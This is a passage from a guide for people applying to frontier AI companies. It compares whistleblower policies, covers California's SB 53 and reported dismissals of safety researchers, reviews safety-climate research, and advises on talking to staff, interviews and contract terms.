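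The Future of Life Institute compared companies' policies in its July 2026 index, using international standards and adding requirements specific to AI. By those standards, a good policy has these features.

- It protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and it explicitly covers breaches of the company's safety framework.
- Staff can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigator. They can also report a top executive without going through that executive's subordinates.
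- It names the kinds of retaliation it forbids, protects people who make honest mistakes, and makes clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent anyone from reporting a safety problem.
- The company acknowledges a report within seven days, gives feedback within three months, and allows an appeal to someone independent.
- After the investigation, it watches for retaliation for at least a year. It also measures how well the system works.

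The institute split its standards into 29 items and scored each from 0 to 10. The table gives the averages for the five companies this report follows.

| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
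| Checks on the system itself (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

An applicant can ignore the order of the top three. The overall average gives each group of items equal weight, so one AI safety item counts twice as much as one on reporting channels. If all 29 items counted equally, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each score between 5.8 and 5.9, with Google very slightly ahead.

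The institute also gave a zero wherever it found no information, so a low score can mean a weak policy or a private one. Google has no public policy, and much of its score comes from its answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, so a candidate can check the wording before accepting an offer.

The scores for individual items are more useful than the averages because the policies have different weaknesses. Anthropic scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, but 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and 0 for both deadlines. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting and 10 for the other three. OpenAI also scored 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies or regulators, and 2 for protecting those who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators, suppressed safety results or disclosed too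 little about risks. Those parts of its policy are especially relevant to candidates whose job would involve working with outside evaluators.

All five companies scored zero for tracking how well their systems for reporting problems work. Without figures on how many people used them and what happened to those people afterwards, applicants can judge only what a company has promised.

### What SB 53 protects

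California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection that a company cannot withdraw by rewriting its policy. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same concerns and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in an Illinois law, SB 315.

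The protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably covers a safety researcher but not a communications officer. The danger must also be specific and catastrophic. An employee who thinks a launch is rushed, but cannot point to a particular danger or a broken rule, may have no protection under this law.

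Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law protects reports to the authorities and reports through the company's own channels. A private evaluator such as METR is not an authority, even if the company invited it in, and a conversation with a researcher at another organisation is even further from what the law describes. Safety staff have such conversations all the time, and OpenAI's most serious recent dispute with its own researchers was about them.

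### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported case of retaliation at OpenAI since the summer of 2025, apart from one disputed dismissal in January. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed plans for erotica in ChatGPT, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A careful company would also dismiss an executive for discrimination, so an applicant who doesn't know which account is true can learn little from the case.

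Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose what they were or link the firings to METR or the break-in.

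The three gave their own account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
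- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees called OpenAI's reasons pretexts, which the company denies. The three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about weaknesses in monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

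According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company specifically suspected them of leaking model designs to him. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

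OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. A company that takes the theft of its models seriously must be willing to dismiss people who are careless with secrets, including safety researchers. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but security-minded people also use them routinely, and they leave little evidence for either side.

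Outsiders still don't know what the three shared, whether OpenAI's rules forbade it, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. How those colleagues were treated would be the most revealing. If OpenAI also dismisses product engineers who chat about their work with friends at other companies, it is strict about secrecy, but the researchers' explanation becomes much more likely if it dismisses only people who talk to safety investigators.

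The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November for an answer. According to Constantin, they also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on safety, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later disputed the company's version, and Mowshowitz describes his side in *OpenAI #8*. They disagreed partly about how much contact with outside researchers was normal at the company. Two similar disputes in under three years suggest that OpenAI had not made its rules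 on outside contact clear enough, whoever was right about each dismissal.

For now, an applicant should count the October dismissals as moderate evidence against OpenAI. They would be strong evidence if the researchers' account were proved, and almost none if OpenAI showed that the researchers had leaked model designs. Candidates for its safety team have a more immediate problem, because the researchers wrote that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and staff may well become more cautious with outside evaluators even if OpenAI acted fairly. The three researchers also feared that the company would use the affair to end METR's work or narrow its access. Applicants can check this by watching whether METR keeps publishing reviews of OpenAI, and on what terms.

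### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

An accusation of retaliation is easier to judge once a court or tribunal has heard it. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. The judge rejected all three of her claims. A candidate who relied on headlines would have counted her case as retaliation. At the time of the July index, Google was also disputing a claim by an AI engineer at DeepMind, who said it had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel.

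Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams is less open to dispute, because Meta itself brought the case. Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta argued that she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency ruling from an arbitrator, a private judge provided for in their contract. The ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. In June 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

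The arbitrator was enforcing a contract, so the ruling does not settle whether the book is accurate. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy and had no part in testing AI models. But Meta could have chosen not to enforce the contract, and by enforcing it, the company showed other employees what might happen to them if they criticized it.

Meta's written policy would not have prepared an applicant for this. The company scored 10 out of 10 for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation, but 0 on the item that applied to Wynn-Williams, a statement that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent people from raising safety problems. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta's active enforcement of such an agreement undermined its reasonable scores. In July 2024, by contrast, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. An applicant should therefore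 expect to hear less from unhappy former staff of Meta than from those of Anthropic, even if the two companies treated their employees equally well.

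## Talking to current and former staff

Most of what employees know about a company never appears in news reports or court records, so an applicant has to ask them. In other industries, researchers have found a real but modest link between employees' opinions and later trouble.

### How well employees' opinions predict accidents

Industrial psychologists use questionnaires to measure "safety climate", employees' perceptions of how their workplace handles safety, and compare the answers with accident records. They express the link as a correlation between −1 and 1, where zero means no link and a negative number means that workplaces with better ratings tended to have fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that goes along with the ratings.

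*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies. Across 421 work groups, the correlation between a group's shared view of its safety climate and its accidents was −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents. For the opinions of 27,639 individuals, the correlation was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2%. A view that a whole group shares is therefore better evidence about safety than one employee's opinion.

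Most of those studies measured opinions and accidents at about the same time, so some employees may have rated the climate badly because they had already seen accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined the two orders of measurement separately. The correlation was −0.24 when researchers surveyed groups before counting injuries, and −0.29 when they surveyed them afterwards. Injuries therefore predicted later opinions at least as well as opinions predicted later injuries.

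The same thing could happen at AI companies. OpenAI's employees may speak worse of its safety culture now than they did before the Hugging Face break-in, even if the company has improved since. Employees of a company that has avoided incidents only by luck may speak too well of its safety culture.

Beus and colleagues also found that the most dependable predictor of later injuries was how committed employees thought their managers were to safety. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues used data from 42 chemical plants to examine how long a survey of such opinions stays useful. According to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, the surveys predicted incidents best within a month, and the lead researcher said they had "basically no predictive power" by four months.

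Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI, because the worst accidents are rare and could harm people far from the site. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear sites. Workers were invited at random, and 48% replied. Sites with better safety culture scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the next (−0.27). Some other links, including the one with human errors, faded after a year.

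Workers' ratings of their own attitudes were the least useful. They rated statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" 6.54 out of 7 on average, and those ratings were unrelated to most measures of a site's safety. Ratings of whether staff promptly reported problems were much more useful. Sites that scored badly on these had more safety complaints to the regulator that year and the next.

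Workers at the same site also disagreed a great deal. The study's figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in overall scores lay between sites, and the rest lay between colleagues. If someone averaged the scores of n randomly chosen workers at each site, the share of the variation in those averages that reflected real differences between sites would be

n × 0.06 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.06)

With the 46 people who answered at a typical site, about 75% of the variation in sites' average ratings reflects real differences between sites. With five people, the figure is about 24%, so if an applicant asks five employees to rate a company's safety culture, the result will depend mostly on which five they reach. A description of a particular event can be useful even from one person, because the applicant can check it.

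Morrow and colleagues say they do not know whether their results apply to other industries. Their study can't be repeated across frontier AI companies because there are too few of them, and they have no common count of near misses to compare with staff opinions. The nuclear survey also found no significant link between overall scores and ordinary workplace injuries, which is a reason not to apply results about falls and burns directly to AI. The research supports talking to staff, but it doesn't show how much weight an applicant should give a bad report from inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

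### Employee reviews and corporate misconduct

Other researchers have used reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) reasoned that many employees see the pressures that lead to misconduct well before the public does. At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, aggressive sales targets led staff to open two million fake accounts.

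*Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* uses reviews of more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, with a vocabulary of over 11,500 words. An algorithm learned which words were more common before a company broke the law. These words included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "strict", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Good Jobs First. The researchers then tested the algorithm's risk score on cases it had not learned from.

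The score helped predict violations even after Campbell and Shang controlled for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and earlier violations. It also added information that the star ratings lacked. It worked best over longer periods and for companies with little history of misconduct, which is encouraging for applicants because most frontier AI companies are young.

Zhou and Makridis, in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that the average rating was 0.20 standard deviations lower while financial misconduct was under way but still secret. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. After the misconduct became public, ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations, so here too they fell more after the news than before it.

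A difference that small can be detectable across thousands of companies and still be useless for judging one. Both studies also concern misconduct, and much of what worries applicants to AI companies is legal. Anthropic, for example, broke no law when it dropped its pause pledge. Some of the warning words may even be good signs at an AI company, where a "strict" employer could be one that protects its model weights properly.

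### Why friendly contacts can mislead

Current staff are the easiest to reach and usually the most favourable. 80,000 Hours expects most of them to be honest about the good they think the company does, but warns that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". People who lose that belief tend to leave, so candidates who talk only to current staff are less likely to hear from them. Researchers who survey workers about injuries face a similar problem. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of Ethiopian building workers, notes that its survey may have missed people who had left the job because of their injuries.

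Current staff also own shares, which may be worth more than everything else they have. Someone who has doubts but stays for the money has a reason to play those doubts down, to themselves as well as to an applicant. Staff can also adopt their colleagues' views. Some people who advised 80,000 Hours warned against working at these companies partly because colleagues might change a new employee's mind without giving good reasons.

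Former staff are freer to talk than current staff, but they may be angry or want to justify having left, and some work for a competitor. They may also be biased in the company's favor, because many still own shares in it and some have signed non-disparagement agreements. An applicant can ask former employees whether they still hold shares and whether any agreement limits what they can say, though someone who won't answer may simply be careful.

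Contacts supplied by a recruiter are less informative than employees picked at random, because the company chooses them. Suppose 80% of the safety staff at a careful company would say that managers listen to them, and 40% at a careless one. The probability that three randomly picked employees would all say so is 0.8³, or 0.51, at the careful company and 0.4³, or 0.06, at the careless one. The likelihood ratio is 8, which would raise an applicant's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to 89%. But a recruiter at either company could find three satisfied people, so the ratio for recruiter-supplied contacts is about 1, and the applicant learns almost nothing from them.

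People who give career advice may also have ties to AI companies. For instance, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Five people to look for

Applicants cannot interview a random sample of a company's staff, so the practical alternative is to choose people who have different biases and see different parts of the company.

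| Person | What they can describe | Main weakness | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team you would join | Daily work, resources, what managers do with results | Wants to fill the job | Recent papers and system cards |
| Someone on a product or training team | Whether safety work ever changes their plans | May see only part of a dispute | Engineering talks, launch posts |
| Someone who left in the past year | What the company was like without a recruiter listening | May be aggrieved or still own shares | Older author lists checked against current profiles |
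| Someone who lost an internal argument | How managers treat objectors | Knows their own side best | Public disagreements, or by asking the other contacts about themselves |
| An outside collaborator | How the company treats people it doesn't employ | May depend on the company for access | Co-authors, evaluators, contractors |

Applicants are most likely to skip talking to a product or training engineer, who may be the most useful person to ask. A safety researcher may believe that a report influenced a launch, but the person who ran the launch knows whether anyone working on it read the report. If a recruiter offers "a chat with someone on the team", the applicant can ask for a particular engineer by name. A refusal proves little, since people are busy, but a company that lets applicants choose gives up some control over what they hear.

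At least one contact should be senior. Zhou and Makridis found that while misconduct was still secret, employees' ratings of their company fell mainly among older employees, those in the headquarters' state and those likely to be managers. Other employees seem to have learned of the misconduct from the news. Similarly, a junior researcher in a satellite office may sincerely say that all is well because nobody has told them about a problem.

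People who have lost an argument about safety are the hardest to find, and asking employees to name them could get everyone into trouble. Candidates can more safely ask each contact whether they have ever lost such an argument. A few people have disagreed in public, such as the two Anthropic employees who endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026.

Applicants without connections can get free one-to-one advice from 80,000 Hours, which can also introduce them to others in AI safety. Speaking to former staff and outside collaborators early helps, because they can suggest which events to ask about. An applicant who can manage only two conversations beyond those the company arranges should probably choose someone from product or training and someone who left recently.

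### Protecting the people who talk

An employee who speaks frankly to an applicant takes a risk for someone they may never meet again. California's SB 53 probably does not protect a private conversation with a job candidate.

The best protection is to avoid learning secrets. An applicant can begin by saying that they don't want confidential information, and change the subject if the contact starts to describe an unreleased model, a security weakness or a colleague's private complaint. Nearly everything an applicant needs to know about safety culture concerns how people behaved, and a contact can often describe that without technical details.

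Candidates should send the first message to a personal account, not a work address or company chat system, and then let the contact choose how to talk. A phone call about publicly known events is easier to defend than an encrypted chat about private ones, because secretive methods can themselves raise suspicion. OpenAI reportedly treated disappearing messages as suspicious when it investigated the three safety researchers it later dismissed.

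Applicants' notes should record each contact's type of role, the date and whether they saw the event themselves, but not their name. Details can also identify a source. If only four people attended a meeting, telling a recruiter what happened there could reveal who described it. It is better to ask the next contact an open question and see whether they mention the same event, which protects the first person and tests the story more fairly.

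### Eight questions about events

The nuclear survey suggests that asking people whether they care about safety tells an applicant almost nothing, because nearly everyone will say yes. The questions below are about past events instead. Useful follow-ups are when it happened, who made the decision and what changed afterwards. Most staff owe their employer confidentiality, so "I can't discuss that" is not a bad sign, and the applicant can ask for an older or public example.

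1. "When did a safety finding last delay or change a release?" A good answer includes a rough date, the kind of problem and the person or committee that decided to wait. Staff could easily rehearse a case the company has publicised, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so ask for a smaller one too. The model's system card may mention the change.

2. "Who read your team's last safety report, and what did they do about it?" Look for someone with authority over the launch who had to respond. "Leadership is very engaged" could be true anywhere. The company's safety framework should name whoever is responsible for the decision, and a contact who has never heard of that person or committee is a warning.

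3. "What did your team last ask for and not get?" Nearly every researcher wants more chips, so a complaint means little by itself. It means more if the contact can say who refused and what work stopped as a result. Ask someone on a training team whose jobs stop first when chips run short. Neither person has to reveal any numbers. At OpenAI in early 2024, this question might have exposed the superalignment team's shortage months before the press did.

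4. "Which safety rule last slowed you down, and did anyone waive it?" This one suits product and training staff. An engineer who grumbles about a three-day wait for approval is better evidence than one who explains that safety and speed go together. Check whether a second engineer remembers the same rule. People who train OpenAI's models, for example, ought to have noticed the cost of the new monitoring it introduced in 2026.

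5. "How long did it take someone to act on the last serious warning you know about?" A slow response can still reflect fairly well on a company if the contact admits it and can describe what changed. The existence of a hotline is the rehearsed answer. Published incident reports, such as OpenAI's on the Hugging Face break-in, often give dates to compare.

6. "Have you ever lost an argument about safety, and what happened next?" The most reassuring answer comes from someone who can explain why they lost, still thinks they were right and has kept their responsibilities. "We disagree and commit" describes a policy and not an event. A public career profile may show whether the person changed jobs afterwards, though not why.

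7. "What can't you publish or show to an outside evaluator, and who decides?" Ask for the rule and not for the material. An informative answer explains how to appeal and whether anyone has done so successfully. "We publish a lot" avoids the question. An outside collaborator can say whether the company tried to change a report's wording.

8. "What has the company done that surprised you?" Former staff can answer for the period since they left. A critic who mentions something the company did well, or an admirer who mentions a failure, is probably weighing the evidence and not just repeating a settled opinion. It is easy to prepare a harmless example, so check whether the event involved a real sacrifice or a real lapse, using the promise ledger or news reports.

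An applicant should compare what the answers leave out as well as what they contain. If five people at a company that has launched several models this year cannot recall a finding that changed anything, that is a moderately bad sign, and a worse one if any of them ran a launch. If all five tell the same story, they may have heard it at the same staff meeting, in which case the five accounts count as roughly one. When two people contradict each other, the applicant can ask each how they know before deciding that one is wrong. A researcher who says a test delayed a launch and an engineer who blames a shortage of chips could both be right.

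### Using Glassdoor and Blind

Anonymous sites let applicants read the views of people who would never agree to a call. The best known are Glassdoor and Blind, a discussion app that checks users' employers through their work email addresses. Anonymity makes it easier for reviewers to be candid, but applicants cannot ask them follow-up questions, so they cannot find out whether a reviewer who calls the company reckless worked on model safety or in sales.

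Employers can influence the reviews on sites such as Glassdoor. A company that needs to recruit gains a good deal from better ratings, while an unhappy employee who writes a review takes a small risk and gains almost nothing. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 400 companies with unusually large single-month jumps in the number of Glassdoor reviews, and most of those jumps were disproportionately positive. Even if every review is honest, asking satisfied staff to post makes the average misleading because, like a recruiter's choice of contacts, it favors people with positive views. Changes to a review site can also shift ratings. In April 2012 Glassdoor stopped requiring reviewers to fill in every field, and five-star reviews seem to have become more common almost immediately.

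Overall ratings for Google and Meta are also nearly irrelevant to a safety candidate, because many employees there have jobs unrelated to training AI models. A safety team of 30 people may have no reviews. Campbell and Shang could overcome these problems because their algorithm looked for faint patterns across thousands of companies, which a candidate can't do by reading 20 reviews of one company.

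Applicants will learn more from the text of employee reviews than from the star ratings. They can sort reviews by date, set aside any sudden run of short, glowing ones, and look for a specific complaint that recurs over many months, such as managers punishing people who raise problems. Angry reviews posted soon after a public scandal mostly repeat what is already known, so complaints from before it are more informative. Even a recurring complaint should only slightly change an applicant's view of the safety culture until someone they can question confirms it.

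Reading old threads on Blind puts other people at less risk than posting a question. If the question names a small team, the team's managers may be able to guess who replied.

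## Interviews, offers and terms to settle before signing

A company chooses who interviews an applicant, so it can stage an interview more easily than a private call with a former employee. Applicants still learn something from interviews, though many read too much into them. Once they have an offer, they can also make requests and see what the company will put in writing.

### Judging a company by its interviewers

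Rynes, Bretz and Gerhart (1990), in *The Importance of Recruitment in Job Choice*, followed 41 students at an American university through a job-hunting season. Careers staff had picked the students to be as varied as possible. Researchers interviewed each student twice, roughly two months apart, about why they had come to like some companies and lost interest in others. On average, the students attended 18 campus interviews, made six to seven visits to employers and received three offers.

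The researchers asked how much a very good or very bad recruiter affected the students' willingness to accept an offer. Nineteen said strongly, 19 said somewhat, and three said little or not at all. By the second round, 35 students had lost interest in a company they once favoured, and 20 of them gave its recruiters or its handling of the process as a reason. Recruiters mattered most when students knew little else about the company, or when the recruiter did the kind of work the student wanted to do.

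The study shows what applicants infer, but the researchers did not follow the students into their jobs to check whether they were right. Some of the inferences were probably wrong. Of the 39 students who had waited a very long time to hear from a company, 28 thought it preferred someone else and 21 thought it was disorganised; 12 gave both explanations. Students with more offers were more likely to blame the company, so their explanations depended partly on their confidence. Many students also distrusted campus recruiters' motives but hardly ever questioned the motives of people they met at the company's offices, although those people also had vacancies to fill.

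Some women drew a better-founded inference from how many female managers they met. Rynes and colleagues cite research showing that women's pay and promotion prospects are better where more women already work, especially in senior jobs. The number of female managers is therefore better evidence about the organisation than a warm welcome, which may reflect only the person giving it. A safety candidate can similarly note whether anyone on the interview schedule has run a launch or has a say over releases.

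Interviewers also try to make a particular impression on applicants. *How and Why Do Interviewers Try to Make Impressions on Applicants?* (Wilhelmy, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2016) found that they do this in many ways, from their word choice and tone of voice to how they run the process. An applicant who leaves thinking the interviewers are thoughtful may be right, but still not know whose decision prevails when a test result could delay a launch.

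### What an honest job preview is worth

An interviewer who admits the job has drawbacks seems more trustworthy than one who praises everything. Psychologists have tested a formal version of this, the realistic job preview, in which an employer tells applicants about both the good and bad parts of a job.

Solove (2015), in *Too Legit to Quit?*, reviews four meta-analyses, each pooling many earlier studies, that found correlations between −0.04 and −0.09 between giving a preview and staff leaving. The most recent, from 2011, put the correlation with voluntary departures at −0.07. If a company gave previews to half its recruits and half of all recruits later quit, that correlation would mean that 46.5% of those who had the preview quit, against 53.5% of the others. Previews lowered applicants' expectations somewhat more than they lowered turnover, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.18, and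 had almost no effect on job satisfaction. In her own study of a call centre, Solove found less turnover after a preview, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a research summary written for child welfare agencies, reports that previews make an organisation seem more honest but less attractive. An early meta-analysis had found that they made employers seem less honest, but it was based on only four studies.

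A careless company can therefore gain some trust by admitting to drawbacks, and it can choose which ones to admit. The experiments measured how employees felt and whether they stayed, not whether candid employers kept difficult promises. An AI company can admit to long hours and constant reorganisation without mentioning a safety check it skipped. An admission is better evidence if it concerns safety and might put a good candidate off.

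Previews also tend to be vague. Solove points out that several studies gave every applicant the same general description of supervision, even though they would work for different supervisors at different sites. Candidates for a safety team face a similar problem when they hear that "leadership cares about this". They learn more by asking what their own future manager did the last time a product team ignored the safety team's advice.

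### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other candidates remember a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

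The stock question seems to be fairly new. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has had a culture interview since its first day, but two former employees said the interview did not always include this question. Posts on Blind suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025. One of Axios' sources said chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

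The question is some evidence that Anthropic wants recruits who would accept a large personal loss for the sake of safety. That could matter in a crisis. In 2023 OpenAI's employees, many of them about to sell shares, helped reverse their board's decision to remove Sam Altman. Employees who had joined knowing their shares might become worthless would be less likely to revolt against an expensive pause. But applicants answer before they own any shares, and someone who answers sincerely may feel differently four years later with a fortune at stake.

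Candidates can also rehearse their answers. Kleinmann and Klehe, who study how people present themselves in job interviews, describe how candidates can try to be liked by emphasising values they share with the interviewer. In 1990, Rynes and colleagues warned employers that students passed interview questions on to one another. Today a candidate can read about Anthropic's question online, and Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews.

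Rehearsal could weaken the test considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all applicants would put safety before their shares. If 90% of them give a convincing answer and only 30% of the others do, 75% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises the 30% to 80%, only about 53% of those who pass are sincere, barely more than the 50% among all applicants.

An honest answer to the question may even count against a candidate. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is one anonymous account of an interviewer's apparent reaction, and it is unclear whether Anthropic rejected the writer. But a company that wants staff to speak up about unwelcome facts should be pleased when a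 candidate admits one.

The interview is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's leaders. It tests how a recruit would feel about a decision only the leaders could make, and asking requires almost no sacrifice from them. A careless company would also like employees who care more about the mission than about money, since they may complain less and stay longer. Candidates were apparently hearing the question in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge. An applicant could not have relied on the interview to predict that change, though the change doesn't prove the question was insincere, because the company was not choosing between safety and keeping its stock from becoming worthless.

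A candidate can in turn ask the interviewer what would have to happen for the company to give up its most profitable model, and who would decide. The answer is worth comparing with the company's safety framework. The same question works at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other AI company, whether or not it holds a culture interview.

### What to notice during the interviews

Candidates can test whether interviewers disagree openly by asking several of them, separately, which part of the company's safety framework is weakest. If they give different answers and explain them, they probably feel free to criticise the company in front of a stranger. Identical answers may mean someone briefed them, or just that the framework has one obvious weakness. A company could coach its interviewers to disagree about something harmless, so disagreement about whether a particular model should have launched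 is better evidence. It is better still if a junior employee contradicts a senior one in the room.

Candidates can ask the hiring manager to name a safety argument the team lost. The answer is more revealing from a hiring manager than from most employees, because the manager is trying to fill a job and has a reason to avoid the subject. If the manager can't think of an example, the team may have little contact with the people who launch products, or may avoid arguments it expects to lose.

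**The company may steer the applicant away from a safety role.** This can be innocent, since another team may suit the person better or someone else may have taken the safety job. The applicant can ask whether the original vacancy is still open and, if it isn't, who will do that work. Cancelling the job altogether is evidence about the company's priorities, but there is little to infer about its culture if the job still exists and the company simply rates the applicant more highly as a product engineer.

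Slow replies, muddled schedules and brusque interviewers deserve much less weight. They may be good reasons not to want the job, but how a company treats candidates is weak evidence of how carefully it handles safety.

### Why hard requests should wait for the offer

Questions about how the company works belong in the interviews, but requests that it change something are safer after an offer. Before then, the company can drop a demanding candidate and lose almost nothing. By the time it makes an offer, it has spent many hours of staff time choosing that person, and losing them means returning to the second choice or starting again.

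An anonymous employee of one AI company has published advice on asking for safety improvements when responding to a job offer. The employee suggests thanking the company and explaining that a few changes would make the decision easy, such as a larger safety team, more public explanation of the company's safety strategy, independent audits and a board with real power. The employee also advises candidates who decline an offer over safety to tell the recruiter why, because the recruiter may have to explain the loss to a manager. The employee expects requests to work best when many candidates ask for the same few things.

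The employee says they have seen people with offers win concessions and have heard recruiters say that such requests influence a company's strategy. They have never heard of a company withdrawing an offer over a safety request, though they cannot rule it out, and they warn readers against making such requests before receiving an offer.

This evidence is thin, as the employee calls it anecdotal and does not identify the companies, the candidates or what they won. A company might have told a candidate that it was granting a request to enlarge its safety team when it already planned to do so. People who asked and got nothing may also be less likely to talk about it. One supporting example, Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract, followed protests by thousands of existing employees rather than a request from one recruit.

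A polite request carries little risk, and the reply can be informative. Applicants will probably have more success with requests about their own job than with requests to reform the company. For example, a hiring manager may be able to promise that a researcher can attend launch reviews, but probably can't promise a new board.

A source familiar with Anthropic's hiring told Axios that the company does not negotiate its offers. A fixed pay scale can be a fair way to treat recruits, so a refusal to negotiate pay is not a bad sign about safety. Other terms may still be negotiable, since at least one recruit has agreed special arrangements with Anthropic about what he could publish.

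### Terms to get in writing

The table lists the terms that most affect whether someone can do safety work and speak honestly about it. The last column describes common practice in the United States. Employment law differs between states and countries, so anyone with much at stake should have a lawyer read the contract.

| Term | What to settle | What the company can usually change later |
|---|---|---|
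| Role and reporting line | The team, the manager, the main purpose of the job, and what happens if any of these change | Nearly all of it, unless the contract limits changes |
| Publishing and speaking | Which subjects need approval, who gives it and how quickly | A general policy at any time; a signed personal agreement only as its wording allows |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement | What counts as confidential, and whether any clause restricts criticism during or after employment | Signed terms only with the employee's consent, but it may present new ones when the person leaves |
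| Shares after leaving | What happens to vested and unvested shares, and whether the company can buy them back or block a sale | Future awards freely; existing ones as far as the share plan allows |
| Computing power | The amount per quarter, the type of chip and who decides when there is a shortage | Almost all of it, since this is normally a budget decision |

A signed contract generally binds the company more firmly than a staff handbook, and a handbook more than a recruiter's assurances. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed document replaces anything the two sides said or wrote before. If a recruiter has promised something important by email, the applicant should ask for it to be written into the contract.

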